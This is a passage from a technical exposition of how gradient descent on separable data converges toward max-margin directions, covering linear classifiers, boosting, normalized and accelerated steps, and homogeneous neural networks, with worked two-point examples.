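The factor log t comes from the size of the gradient. If w = gŵ, every support vector has margin g and contributes to the gradient in proportion to exp(−g). The growth rate of g is then proportional to exp(−g), so g grows like log t.

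This argument assumes that the direction converges, which is part of what needs proving.

### Bounding the remainder

The full proof avoids that assumption by starting from ŵ, which exists for any separable dataset. It is short for gradient flow on the exponential loss. Let α_i be the dual weights of the hard-margin solution, and choose a fixed vector w̃ such that

exp(−w̃·z_i) = α_i for every support vector

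Consider the curve ŵ log t + w̃. A support vector has margin log t + w̃·z_i on this curve, so it contributes α_i z_i/t to the negative gradient. Together the support vectors contribute ŵ/t, which is the velocity of the curve. The curve would therefore solve the gradient flow equation if there were no other examples.

Let r(t) = w(t) − ŵ log t − w̃ be the deviation of the true weights from this curve. Differentiating gives

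½ d‖r‖²/dt = (1/t) Σ_support α_i (exp(−r·z_i) − 1)(r·z_i) + Σ_others exp(−w·z_i)(r·z_i)

The sum over support vectors is never positive, because exp(−a) − 1 and a always have opposite signs. A support vector's pull is weaker than on the curve when its margin is larger than on the curve, and stronger when its margin is smaller, so the deviation shrinks in both cases.

The other examples can increase the deviation, but only by a bounded amount. Their margins under ŵ are all at least some θ > 1, so exp(−w·z_i) contributes a factor of at most 1/t^θ to each term of the second sum. The term's other factors are a constant and exp(−r·z_i)(r·z_i), which is at most 1. The second sum is therefore at most C/t^θ for some constant C, and the integral of 1/t^θ from 1 to infinity is finite because θ > 1. So r stays bounded, and so does ρ = w̃ + r.

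Finite steps and other exponential-tailed losses add more error terms. The squared step lengths have a finite sum, as shown above. Replacing log(t + 1) − log t by 1/t adds an error of at most about 1/t² per step, and the difference between the loss and a pure exponential adds terms that shrink faster than 1/t by some power of t. These errors also have finite sums, so the remainder stays bounded.

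The step size and the starting point affect only ρ. For finite steps, the condition on w̃ becomes η exp(−w̃·z_i) = α_i, which adds ŵ log η to w̃. With squared loss, by contrast, the starting point can change which perfect fit gradient descent reaches.

### The two points under gradient flow

For z1 = (1, 2) and z2 = (1, −1), the dual weights are 1/3 and 2/3, so w̃ must satisfy

w̃1 + 2w̃2 = log 3 and w̃1 − w̃2 = log(3/2)

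The solution is w̃ = (0.636, 0.231). Both points are support vectors and they span the plane, in which case the deviation r goes to zero. The weights therefore approach (log t + 0.636, 0.231). Starting from w = 0, gradient flow gives:

| Time t | w1 | w2 | Loss | Normalized margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.206 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 0.231 | 0.095 | 0.920 |
| 100 | 5.25 | 0.231 | 0.0099 | 0.955 |
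| 10,000 | 9.85 | 0.231 | 0.0001 | 0.976 |
| 1 million | 14.45 | 0.231 | 0.000001 | 0.984 |
| 6.4 billion | 23.22 | 0.231 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.990 |

The second weight settles at 0.231, although it is zero in the max-margin direction. The max-margin direction contains twice as much of z2 as of z1, so the coefficient of z2 in the gradient must be twice that of z1. The margin of z2 must then stay log 2, about 0.69, below the margin of z1. Gradient flow never makes the two margins equal, but their difference becomes small compared with the margins, which grow like log t.

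### A fast loss and a slow margin

The loss in the table is close to 1/t. In general, under gradient flow, each support vector contributes about α_i/t to the loss, and the dual weights α_i sum to ‖ŵ‖², so the loss is about ‖ŵ‖²/t. The normalized margin approaches its maximum much more slowly, with a gap of order 1/log t. On the two points the gap is about 0.231/log t, so halving it requires roughly squaring the training time. The normalized margin would not reach 0.999 until about t = 10¹⁰⁰.

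The direction converges slowly for the same reason. Its distance from the max-margin direction is about the length of the component of ρ perpendicular to ŵ, divided by ‖ŵ‖ log t. Soudry and colleagues use a single example at (1, 0) to show that this rate cannot be improved in general. Gradient flow increases w1 like log t but never changes w2, so any initial error in w2 remains and shrinks only relative to w1. The margin gap in this example is of order 1/log² t, so the two-point example better illustrates the 1/log t rate for the margin.

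These rates describe the end of training, but much of the alignment happens earlier. On the two points, the normalized margin is already 0.92 at t = 10. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) proves that rough alignment comes much sooner than the asymptotic rate suggests. If no example is longer than 1 and the largest margin is γ, this early guarantee typically reaches a cosine of about √γ between the weights and the max-margin direction. For γ = 0.25, that is an angle of 60 degrees, compared with about 76 degrees from the classical perceptron analysis. Getting arbitrarily close to the max-margin direction still requires the slow final phase.

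The slow rate also depends on keeping the step size fixed. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) gives margin gaps of order 1/t for normalized gradient descent and (log t)/t² for accelerated methods.

Soudry and colleagues conclude from the contrast between the two rates that the classifier can still be changing when the training loss is tiny, and that the loss on held-out data can be misleading. For example, the max-margin classifier gets a held-out example with z = (−0.5, 1) wrong. The logistic loss on this example rises from about 2.5 at t = 100 to 7.0 at t = 1 million, although the prediction is the same at both times. If the max-margin classifier gets even one held-out example wrong, the total held-out loss eventually grows at least in proportion to log t, even if the error rate is falling. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional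 network, and they recommend watching the held-out error rate when deciding whether to stop.

### Degenerate datasets

The proof needs a vector w̃ with exp(−w̃·z_i) = α_i for every support vector z_i. No such w̃ exists if a support vector has dual weight α_i = 0, because an exponential is never zero. For example, the hard-margin solution for the points z_1 = (1, 0) and z_2 = (1, 1) is ŵ = (1, 0). Both points have margin 1, so both are support vectors, but ŵ = z_1, so α_1 = 1 and α_2 = 0.

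Under gradient flow, w1 grows like log t, and the second weight follows

dw2/dt = exp(−w1 − w2) ≈ exp(−w2)/t

The solution grows like log log t. At t = 1 million, the weights are still about 10 degrees from the max-margin direction, compared with less than 1 degree for the original two points. The normalized margin is 0.984 in both cases. The drift in w2 reduces the margin only slightly because it raises the margin of (1, 1) and doesn't change that of (1, 0).

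For the general case, Soudry and colleagues take the support vectors with dual weight zero and keep only their components perpendicular to the support vectors with positive weight. They solve a new hard-margin problem for these components, and its solution, multiplied by log log t, is the next term of w(t). If that problem is also degenerate, they repeat the procedure to get a term in log log log t, and so on. The remainder is bounded. The distance to the max-margin direction is then of order log log t/log t, but the rates for the margin and the loss do not change.

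Data drawn from a continuous distribution are degenerate with probability zero. In the example, tilting the first point slightly downward gives the second point a positive dual weight, and tilting the first point upward raises the second point's margin above 1. The first version of the theorem excluded degenerate datasets. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky independently covered them, with a weaker bound on the rate.

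### Intercepts and several classes

With an intercept b, supplied by a constant 1 appended to every input, gradient descent converges in direction to the solution of

minimize ‖w‖² + b² subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every i

A standard support vector machine minimizes ‖w‖² alone. Suppose there is a positive example at (2, 1) and a negative one at (0, 1). The support vector machine puts the boundary halfway between them, on the line x1 = 1, with w = (1, 0) and b = −1. Penalizing b² as well gives w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5. This boundary is tilted by about 27 degrees, and each point is 0.89 from it instead of 1. If both points move down by 1, the two solutions agree. The limit of gradient descent therefore depends on the choice of origin, whereas the support vector machine's boundary moves with the data.

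With K classes, the classifier has one weight vector w_k per class and predicts the class with the largest w_k·x. For almost every separable dataset, Soudry and colleagues show that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss gives w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t + ρ_k(t), where each ρ_k is bounded and the vectors ŵ_k solve

minimize Σ_k ‖w_k‖² subject to w_y·x ≥ w_k·x + 1 for every example (x, y) and every k ≠ y

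The cross-entropy loss of an example x with label y is log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(−(w_y − w_k)·x)). Each wrong class k adds an exponential of its own negative margin, so it acts like a separate example in the binary problem.

### Losses with other tails

The max-margin limit depends on the nearest examples eventually dominating the gradient. Suppose two examples have margins g and 2g, with g growing. Under the exponential loss, the farther example's weight relative to the nearer one's is exp(−g), which goes to zero. Under a loss that equals 1/u for large margins u, the slope is −1/u², so the ratio stays at 1/4 and distant examples keep influencing the direction.

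On the two points, such a loss leads to the direction (1, 0.096), with a normalized margin of about 0.90. With the exponential loss, the normalized margin exceeds that value before t = 10.

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the limit is still the max-margin direction if the slope of the loss shrinks faster than every power of 1/u and some technical conditions hold. Their theorem assumes that the directions of the weights and of the gradient converge, which Soudry and colleagues did not need to assume for exponential tails. With polynomial tails, gradient descent can converge to a different direction. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), reaches zero at finite weights, so gradient descent typically stops at a solution that depends on where it started.

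Under similar assumptions, Nacson and colleagues show that with a fixed step size, the exponential tail gives the best convergence rate among the loss tails they study. With heavier tails, the margin gap shrinks no faster than 1/log t, and for a lighter tail like exp(−u²), their bound is the slower 1/√(log t).

In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) prove that, for any convex, strictly decreasing loss, if either gradient descent or the regularization path converges to a direction, both converge to the same one. The regularization path consists of the minimizers of the loss among weight vectors of length at most B, as B grows. The key step is to show that gradient descent never moves away from the minimizer for a given B while its weight vector is shorter than B. For losses with exponential tails, the path converges to the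 max-margin direction. Saharon Rosset, Ji Zhu and Trevor Hastie had established this for similar losses in 2004, using an explicit penalty that shrinks to zero.

With polynomial tails, the margin can be much worse than in the two-point example, because many distant examples can together outweigh a few near ones. For the loss u^(−b), Ji and colleagues construct datasets of n examples on which the largest margin is a constant but the limit direction has a margin of order n^(−1/(b+1)). With b = 1 and 10,000 examples, that is on the order of one hundredth. They also construct a convex loss that alternates between exp(−u) and 1/u infinitely often, at points chosen so that the direction never converges.

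## Linear classifiers: the proof by comparing margin gained with distance traveled

A shorter proof that gradient descent maximizes the margin compares the growth of −log L, where L is the loss, with the growth of the weight vector's length. The quantity −log L is close to the smallest margin. Let γ be the largest normalized margin that any classifier has on the data. If −log L grows at least γ times as fast as the length, the ratio of the two must approach γ. The proof does not require guessing the path of the weights. It also does not use support vectors, so degenerate datasets need no separate treatment. The same comparison shows why fixed steps are slow and how to choose better ones.

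### The smoothed margin

For the exponential loss L(w) = Σ_i exp(−w·z_i) on n examples, the smoothed margin is

γ̃(w) = −log L(w) / ‖w‖

If m is the smallest margin, the example that has it contributes exp(−m) to the loss, and no other example contributes more. The loss therefore lies between exp(−m) and n exp(−m). Taking logarithms and dividing by ‖w‖ gives

γ(w) − (log n)/‖w‖ ≤ γ̃(w) ≤ γ(w)

The smoothed margin never exceeds the normalized margin, and the difference vanishes as the weights grow. For the points z1 = (1, 2) and z2 = (1, −1), the weights (10, 0) have a normalized margin of 1 and a smoothed margin of 0.93. At (100, 0), the smoothed margin is 0.993. The smoothed margin is differentiable at every nonzero w, whereas the normalized margin has a kink wherever two examples tie for the smallest margin. According to Telgarsky, the name "smoothed margin" is recent, but the quantity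 appears throughout the older literature on boosting.

### The ratio argument

Telgarsky's lecture notes simplify a proof from Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*. Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, the weights move with velocity dw/dt = Σ_i exp(−w·z_i) z_i. Let u be the unit vector in the max-margin direction, so that u·z_i ≥ γ for every example. The speed is at least the component of the velocity along u:

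‖dw/dt‖ ≥ u·(dw/dt) = Σ_i exp(−w·z_i) u·z_i ≥ γL

Since the velocity is −∇L, the chain rule gives

d(−log L)/dt = ‖dw/dt‖²/L = ‖dw/dt‖ · (‖dw/dt‖/L) ≥ γ‖dw/dt‖

Speed is distance traveled per unit of time, so every unit of distance raises −log L by at least γ. If the weights start at zero, the initial loss is n, and the distance traveled by time t is at least ‖w(t)‖. Therefore

−log L(w(t)) ≥ γ‖w(t)‖ − log n

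and, after division by ‖w(t)‖,

γ(w(t)) ≥ γ̃(w(t)) ≥ γ − (log n)/‖w(t)‖

The length of the weights goes to infinity and no classifier has a normalized margin above γ, so the normalized margin converges to γ.

The same inequalities bound how fast the margin approaches its maximum. The loss falls at the rate ‖dw/dt‖² ≥ γ²L², which implies L ≤ 1/(γ²t). Since −log L is at most the smallest margin, which is at most γ‖w‖, it follows that ‖w‖ ≥ log(γ²t)/γ. Once γ²t exceeds 1, the margin is within γ log n / log(γ²t) of its maximum. At t = 1 million, this bound on the gap for the two points is 0.050, and the actual gap is 0.016.

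The proof gives a weaker guarantee about the direction of the weights. By the KKT conditions, γu is a weighted average of the support vectors. If a unit vector v has a margin of at least γ − ε on every example, its inner product with that average is also at least γ − ε. So v·u ≥ 1 − ε/γ, and the distance from v to u is at most √(2ε/γ). A margin gap of order 1/log t therefore guarantees a direction error of order at most 1/√(log t), whereas tracking the weight vector gave 1/log t on nondegenerate data.

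### The inequality shared with Novikoff's proof

Both this proof and Novikoff's use a lower bound on the inner product of each update with the best separator u. A perceptron correction adds one example to the weights, so w·u increases by at least γ. Gradient flow adds all the examples at once, with coefficients that sum to L, so w·u increases at a rate of at least γL.

The two proofs use this inequality differently. Novikoff combines it with an upper bound on ‖w‖ to show that the corrections must end. The ratio proof has no such upper bound and instead uses the inequality to show that gradient flow moves fast enough relative to its loss. This works because the velocity points along the gradient of −log L, the quantity whose growth we want to measure. A perceptron correction has no such relation to −log L, so the argument does not apply to it.

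### Origins in boosting

The ratio proof first appeared in work on boosting, where each round changes the vote weight of a single weak classifier. *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting* (Telgarsky, 2013) used it to show that boosting with shortened steps approaches the largest possible ℓ1 margin. The ℓ1 margin is the smallest margin over the training examples, divided by the sum of the absolute vote weights.

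In each round, the algorithm picks the weak classifier whose vote weight has the largest partial derivative of the loss, in absolute value. Let g be the size of that derivative divided by the loss, and let γ now be the largest ℓ1 margin. The best vote, compared with the gradient just as u was above, shows that g ≥ γ. For the exponential loss and weak classifiers with outputs between −1 and 1, a step of length νg, with ν between 0 and 1, multiplies the loss by at most exp(−ν(1 − ν/2)g²). It therefore raises −log L by at least (1 − ν/2)g per unit of ℓ1 distance. After enough rounds t for all margins to be nonnegative,

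ℓ1 margin ≥ γ(1 − ν/2) − (log n)/(νγt)

The term ν/2 comes from taking finite steps. A smaller ν improves the final guarantee but slows progress toward it. Reaching a margin of (1 − ν)γ takes at most 2 log n/(νγ)² rounds.

Jerome Friedman had already proposed shortening the steps, which he called "shrinkage", and boosting software commonly did so. In 2004, Cynthia Rudin, Ingrid Daubechies and Robert Schapire used a dataset of eight examples and eight weak classifiers to show that full AdaBoost steps can fail to maximize the margin. When Telgarsky multiplied AdaBoost's steps on that dataset by 1/2 or less, the margin reached its maximum. The threshold was about 0.92, so a slight reduction was enough on this dataset.

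### The same path at a different speed

Gradient flow on log L follows

dw/dτ = −∇L(w)/L(w)

This velocity points in the same direction as −∇L everywhere, so from the same starting point the two flows trace the same curve at different speeds. The rescaled time τ advances at rate L with respect to t, so it slows as the loss falls. Telgarsky credits Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach with first stating this explicitly, in 2020, although earlier proofs had used rescaled time.

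In rescaled time, u·(dw/dτ) is at least γ, so ‖w‖ ≥ γτ and the margin gap is at most (log n)/(γτ). Since τ grows like (log t)/γ², this 1/τ rate matches the 1/log t rate in original time. The two points both have a first coordinate of 1, so dw1/dτ = 1, and τ equals the first weight when w starts at zero. The normalized margin reaches 0.99 at τ ≈ 23, or t ≈ 6.4 billion.

Rescaling time also changes how gradient flow avoids the contradiction in Novikoff's theorem for smooth curves. In ordinary time, its gain along u shrinks toward zero. In rescaled time, the gain is always at least γ, but the inner product of the velocity and w is a weighted average of the margins, which grows without bound.

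### Normalized gradient descent

Rescaling time does not speed up an algorithm by itself, but it suggests how long the steps should be. Normalized gradient descent takes steps

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t))/L(w(t))

This is ordinary gradient descent with a step size of η/L, which grows exponentially during training. One could instead divide the gradient by its length. If no example is longer than 1, then γL ≤ ‖∇L‖ ≤ L, so the step lengths of the two versions differ by at most a factor of 1/γ. Nacson and colleagues divided by the loss so that their step sizes would not depend on the unknown γ. With η = 1/√(t+1), they proved that the margin gap shrinks like (log t)/√t.

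The proof uses a decreasing step size η because the standard estimate for a finite step loses a fraction η/2 of the gain, as in boosting. A step of normalized gradient descent travels a distance of η‖∇L‖/L, and the estimate guarantees only that −log L increases by at least γ(1 − η/2) per unit of distance. With a constant η, the guaranteed margin is therefore less than γ.

Ji and Telgarsky showed that this shortfall comes from the estimate and not from the algorithm. If no example is longer than 1, a constant η of at most 1 gives

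γ(w(t)) ≥ γ − (log n + 1)/(γηt)

Their proof follows the weights that the gradient puts on the examples:

q_i = exp(−w·z_i)/L(w)

These weights are positive and sum to 1. Each step moves w by η times the weighted average a = Σ_i q_i z_i. The step raises the margin of example i by η a·z_i, so it multiplies q_i by exp(−η a·z_i) before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. This multiplicative update is mirror descent applied to minimizing ½‖a‖² over all possible choices of q.

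The shortest weighted average is γu. Every weighted average has an inner product of at least γ with u, so its length is at least γ, and the KKT conditions show that γu is itself such an average. Therefore, as gradient descent reduces the loss over w, it also solves a second problem, over q, whose solution gives the max-margin direction. In optimization theory, the first problem is called the primal and the second the dual.

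Ji and Telgarsky use this second problem to prove that ‖a‖ never increases, and that each step raises −log L by at least η times the mean of ‖a‖² before and after the step. The total increase is therefore at least Σ η‖a‖² − ½η‖a(0)‖². The subtracted term is fixed, so it becomes negligible as the weights grow, and the margin approaches γ itself. For the logistic loss, they prove a 1/t rate after a start-up phase.

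On the two points, the weights q start at (1/2, 1/2) and approach (1/3, 2/3), the dual weights of the hard-margin solution. As they do, a moves from (1, 0.5) toward (1, 0). The longest example has squared length 5, so after rescaling the theorem allows η = 1/5. With this step size, normalized gradient descent reaches a margin of 0.99 in 117 steps. At that point, ordinary gradient descent would need a step size of about 1.5 billion to make the same update.

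Ji and Telgarsky note that such aggressive step sizes are rare in practice, and they also analyze constant steps, for which the error in the direction is of order (log n)/(log t). They give a dataset on which the error is no smaller than this order, with one example at (0.1, 0) and n − 1 copies of (0.2, 0.2). The max-margin direction is (1, 0), and only the single example is a support vector. The copies push the second weight to at least log(n/2) before their influence fades, and the error in the direction then shrinks only as the first weight slowly grows. Extra examples can therefore delay convergence even when they do not change the max-margin solution.

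Nacson and colleagues also tried normalized steps on neural networks, to which these theorems do not apply. On MNIST, a network with 5,000 hidden units had a test error of 1.4% with normalized steps and 1.91% with ordinary gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, the test errors for a 28-layer residual network were 6.93% and 9.90%, while stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay reached 4.45%. These comparisons do not isolate an effect of the margin, because they measure test error and because normalized steps also reduced the training loss further on MNIST.

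### Acceleration with momentum

If gradient descent on w is mirror descent on q, a faster method for q should yield a faster method for w. Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky (2021), in *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration*, applied Nesterov's accelerated method to the problem of minimizing ½‖a‖². Translated back to w, the result is normalized gradient descent with momentum:

g(t) = t/(t+1) · (g(t−1) + ∇L/L)
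w(t+1) = w(t) − (g(t) + ∇L/L)

The momentum term g accumulates past gradients, so the steps lengthen roughly in proportion to t and ‖w‖ grows like t². The margin gap is at most

4(1 + log n)(1 + 2 log(t+1)) / (γ(t+1)²)

It was not obvious that momentum would preserve the max-margin limit, and the standard analysis of Nesterov's method does not prove that it does. With steps again scaled by 1/5, the accelerated method reaches a margin of 0.99 on the two points in about 20 steps.

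The method also produces an estimate of γ. Any weighted average of the examples has length at least γ, so 2‖g(t)‖/t, the length of one such average, is an upper bound on γ. The square of this bound exceeds γ² by at most 8 log n/(t+1)². Krauth and Mézard's upper bound on the best stability is the length of the perceptron's weights divided by the number of corrections, and it holds for the same reason.

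Simple gradient ascent on the smallest margin, an explicit method, beat all the earlier implicit methods in Ji and colleagues' experiments on the MNIST digits 0 and 1. It did poorly on the digits 3 and 5, which a linear classifier cannot separate, while the methods based on the exponential loss still performed well.

### Stochastic gradients

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch, and the noise in this estimate usually prevents convergence unless the step size shrinks. Separable data are an exception because the gradient on every example goes to zero as the margins grow, and so does the noise. In 2019, Mor Shpigel Nacson, Nathan Srebro and Daniel Soudry proved that, for almost all separable datasets, stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size converges to the max-margin direction at the same 1/log t rate as gradient descent.

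Ji and colleagues propose picking example i with probability q_i instead of uniformly, which makes the average step exactly the normalized gradient step. Each step adds one example, usually one with a small margin, so the method resembles a randomized form of Krauth and Mézard's rule, which always adds the example with the smallest margin. Ji and colleagues prove a margin gap of order 1/√t for a version without momentum.

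### The regularization path

The inequality −log L ≥ γ‖w‖ − log n also shows how close gradient flow's loss stays to that of the regularization path, the curve of weight vectors that minimize the loss under a limit on length, as the limit grows. No vector of length ‖w‖ has a smallest margin above γ‖w‖, so none has a loss below exp(−γ‖w‖). By the inequality, gradient flow from zero has a loss of at most n exp(−γ‖w‖), which is within a factor of n of the best possible for its length.

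The two curves differ. In the two-point example, when the first weight is 23.2, the second is 0.231 under gradient flow and about 0.226 on the regularization path. Their directions converge to the same limit, as the theorem of Ji, Dudík and colleagues implies. Telgarsky explained shrinkage in boosting similarly, showing that short steps stay near the path of minimizers with a limited ℓ1 norm, while full steps can overshoot it.

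### Data that are not separable

On nonseparable data, γ is zero and the ratio argument proves nothing about the whole dataset, but it can still apply to part of it. Telgarsky's 2013 paper divides any dataset into a "hard core" and a remainder. Some weight vector classifies the whole remainder correctly while giving every hard-core example a margin of zero. Any weight vector that gives one hard-core example a positive margin gives another a negative margin.

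Suppose we add two more points to the original two, both with input (0, 1) but with opposite labels. Multiplied by their labels, the new inputs become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and they form the hard core. Their losses keep the second weight finite and eventually bring it to zero. The original points still drive the first weight to infinity, so the direction of the weight vector converges to (1, 0).

For boosting, Telgarsky proved only that the remainder ends up with margins above some positive number. For gradient descent on the logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2018 that the component of the weights in the span of the hard core converges to a finite minimizer, and that the perpendicular component converges in direction to the max-margin solution for the remainder.

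### Large constant steps

The proofs so far for constant step sizes require steps small enough that the loss always falls. In practice, people often train with larger steps, and the loss goes up and down but decreases in the long run. This regime is called the edge of stability. The ratio argument fails there because a step that raises the loss lowers −log L while still adding distance.

Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge*, prove that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the max-margin direction for every constant step size. They assume that the support vectors span the data and have positive dual weights. Their proof splits w into a component along the max-margin direction and a perpendicular component, and it establishes the direction before the loss:

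- The slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than 1, so the perpendicular component cannot overshoot by more than a bounded amount.
- The component along the max-margin direction keeps growing, roughly like (log t)/γ.
- As that component grows, the gradients shrink, and the perpendicular component behaves as if its step size were falling like 1/t. Its oscillations die out.

The perpendicular component converges to the same point for every step size η. On the two points, the second weight converges to 0.231.

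The exponential loss has an unbounded slope, and large steps can make the loss diverge. Wu and colleagues prove this for pairs of examples such as (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1). With a step size of 4 and starting weights of (0, 1), the second weight jumps to −8.4 and then to about 10,900. Its sign flips at every step, and the loss goes to infinity. With the logistic loss and the same starting weights, the second weight stays between −4 and 4.

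Even a limit theorem that holds for every step size can be a poor guide to a realistic training run. Let v = w/η. With the logistic loss, each update of v gives example i a coefficient of 1/(1 + exp(ηv·z_i)). As η grows, this coefficient tends to 1 for misclassified examples and 0 for correctly classified ones. Gradient descent then becomes a perceptron that adds all its misclassified examples at once, as Alexander Tyurin pointed out in 2024. Like any perceptron, it stops updating once it classifies every example correctly.

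With η = 100 on the two points, the first step leads to (100, 50), which classifies both correctly with a normalized margin of only 0.447. Gradient descent continues, but the gradient is of order exp(−50), so the margin of z2 needs about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ steps to rise from 50 to 50.7. Wu and colleagues' theorem allows for such delays, since the upper bounds on its constants grow exponentially with η.

With normalized steps, the weights q concentrate on the example with the smallest margin as η grows, even when that margin is positive. After the first step, the method becomes Krauth and Mézard's rule without a stopping threshold, which does maximize the margin. On the two points, v goes through (1, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (3, 1.5), (4, 0.5) and (5, −0.5), where the normalized margin is already 0.80. In 2025, Ruiqi Zhang, Jingfeng Wu, Licong Lin and Peter Bartlett proved that gradient descent with large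 steps adapted to the current loss separates the data within 1/γ² steps when no example is longer than 1. This is the same as Novikoff's bound, and they showed that no method using only gradients of the full loss can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

In August 2026, Bao analyzed how well the weights align with the max-margin direction early in training, for small constant steps. Weights that start more than 90 degrees from the max-margin direction first move to within 90 degrees of it. The guaranteed cosine then increases like log log t, or roughly like the logarithm of rescaled time, until it reaches a limit set by the data. Bao's lower bound has the same dependence on t, although its constants are far from those of the upper bound when γ is small. The analysis needs a step size of order γ² or less. Bao suspects that larger steps could speed up the early alignment,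 but the proof cannot show this because it treats the effect of finite steps as an error to keep small.

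## Homogeneous networks: a margin that never falls and a direction that settles

Comparing the growth of −log L with the growth of the weights still works for a neural network, but it proves less than for a linear classifier. Lyu and Li showed that once gradient flow brings a homogeneous network's training loss below a fixed threshold, the smoothed margin never decreases. They also showed that every limit point of the weights' direction satisfies the KKT conditions of a hard-margin problem. The margin converges, but not necessarily to the largest value the network could achieve.

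### Assumptions and results

Let m_i(θ) = y_iΦ(θ; x_i) be the margin of example i under a network of degree L. Since L now stands for the degree, we write S for the negative logarithm of the exponential loss:

S(θ) = −log Σ_i exp(−m_i(θ)), γ̃(θ) = S(θ)/‖θ‖^L

As in the linear case, S lies between the smallest margin minus log n and the smallest margin itself, where n is the number of examples. The theorem has four assumptions:

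- The network is homogeneous of degree L in its weights.
- The loss has an exponential tail.
- At some time t0, the total training loss is smaller than the loss of a single example with margin zero. This threshold is 1 for the exponential loss and log 2 for the logistic and cross-entropy losses.
- The output is locally Lipschitz in the weights, meaning that near any point it changes at a bounded rate, and it obeys a chain rule even where it has kinks. Almost every network built from standard layers qualifies.

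A loss below the threshold guarantees perfect training accuracy, because one misclassified example would push the loss above it. Without this assumption, training may make no progress. This can happen in a network with one hidden unit, Φ = v max(0, ux), trained on a single positive example at x = 1. If u starts at −1, the output and the gradient are both zero, so the weights never move and the exponential loss stays at 1.

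After t0, the smoothed margin never decreases, and it strictly increases whenever the direction of the weights is changing. The loss goes to zero and the norm of the weights, ‖θ‖, goes to infinity. The normalized margin can decrease briefly, but it is never more than (log n)/‖θ‖^L above the smoothed margin, so both converge to the same limit.

A ReLU network has no gradient at a kink, so the Clarke subdifferential replaces it there. This is the set of all weighted averages of the limits that gradients at nearby smooth points approach as those points get closer to the kink. For |x| at zero, it is the interval from −1 to 1. Gradient flow on a network with kinks moves along the negative of some vector in the subdifferential.

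### A short proof that the smoothed margin never falls

Telgarsky gives a proof by Ziwei Ji that is much shorter than the original. It uses the rescaled time τ from the linear case, so the weights move with velocity dθ/dτ = ∇S(θ).

The proof starts from Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. Differentiating m_i(cθ) = c^L m_i(θ) with respect to c, and then setting c = 1, gives

θ·∇m_i(θ) = L m_i(θ)

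So lengthening the weights by 1% raises every positive margin by about L%. The gradient of S is a weighted average of the gradients of the margins, Σ_i q_i ∇m_i, with weights q_i = exp(−m_i)/Σ_j exp(−m_j). No margin is smaller than S, and therefore

θ·∇S(θ) = L Σ_i q_i m_i(θ) ≥ L S(θ)

The length of ∇S is at least its component along θ, which is at least L S/‖θ‖. Since S grows at the rate ‖∇S‖², its proportional growth rate satisfies

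(dS/dτ)/S ≥ L‖∇S‖/‖θ‖

The norm ‖θ‖ cannot grow faster than the weights move, so the proportional growth rate of ‖θ‖^L is at most L‖∇S‖/‖θ‖. The numerator of γ̃ therefore grows proportionally at least as fast as the denominator, and γ̃ cannot fall. This argument requires S to be positive or, equivalently, the loss to be below 1. Once S is positive, it stays positive because the loss only decreases.

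The one-unit network shows the theorem at work. Its margin is uv when u is positive, and its largest normalized margin is 1/2, at u = v. Gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared norms of any two layers constant, a result that Telgarsky credits to Simon Du, Wei Hu and Jason Lee. Here that difference is u² − v². Starting from u = 2 and v = 0.5, gradient flow gives:

| Time t | u | v | Loss | Normalized margin | Angle between weights and velocity |
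|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.235 | 62° |
| 17 | 2.69 | 1.86 | 0.0067 | 0.468 | 21° |
| 1,200 | 3.47 | 2.88 | 0.000045 | 0.491 | 11° |
| 13 million | 4.69 | 4.27 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.498 | 5° |

The two weights never become equal, but their difference shrinks relative to their size.

For other exponential-tailed losses, Lyu and Li replace S by the margin at which a single example's loss would equal the whole training loss. If the network's output is also homogeneous in each layer separately, they can divide by the product of the layers' norms instead of ‖θ‖^L, and this version of the smoothed margin also never falls.

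Gradient descent with finite steps is harder to analyze, because γ̃ becomes less smooth as the weights grow, and the error from a constant step size may grow too large. The proof therefore uses another smoothed margin that rises slightly more slowly than γ̃, which leaves room for the error. It requires the network's output to be twice continuously differentiable away from θ = 0, which excludes ReLU but allows, for example, units that square their input. The step size can be a small constant or grow almost as fast as the inverse of the loss.

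### Why the proof stops short of the maximum

In the linear proof, every unit of distance that the weights travel raises −log L by at least γ, the best normalized margin any classifier has. The network proof replaces γ by the margin that the network has at that moment:

dS/dτ ≥ γ̃(θ) · d(‖θ‖^L)/dτ

Telgarsky explains that each unit increase in the Lth power of the norm increases the unnormalized margin by at least the current normalized margin. If the network has a normalized margin of 0.2, this inequality keeps the smoothed margin from falling but does not show that it will improve. Even for a linear classifier, where L = 1, the inequality would prove only that the margin never decreases.

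The linear proof also uses the fact that the max-margin direction u satisfies u·z_i ≥ γ for every example, where z_i is the gradient of that example's margin at every w. Moving along u therefore improves all the margins at a guaranteed rate from any w. In a network, the gradients ∇m_i(θ) change with θ, so a step from the current θ toward the best weights θ* need not improve the margins. For example, a ReLU unit that is inactive on every training example has zero gradient, however useful it would be if active.

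### KKT points of the nonconvex problem

To describe the limit, Lyu and Li use the network version of the hard-margin problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to m_i(θ) ≥ 1 for every i

A KKT point satisfies these constraints and is a nonnegative combination of the margins' gradients,

θ = Σ_i λ_i ∇m_i(θ), with λ_i ≥ 0 and λ_i (m_i(θ) − 1) = 0 for every i

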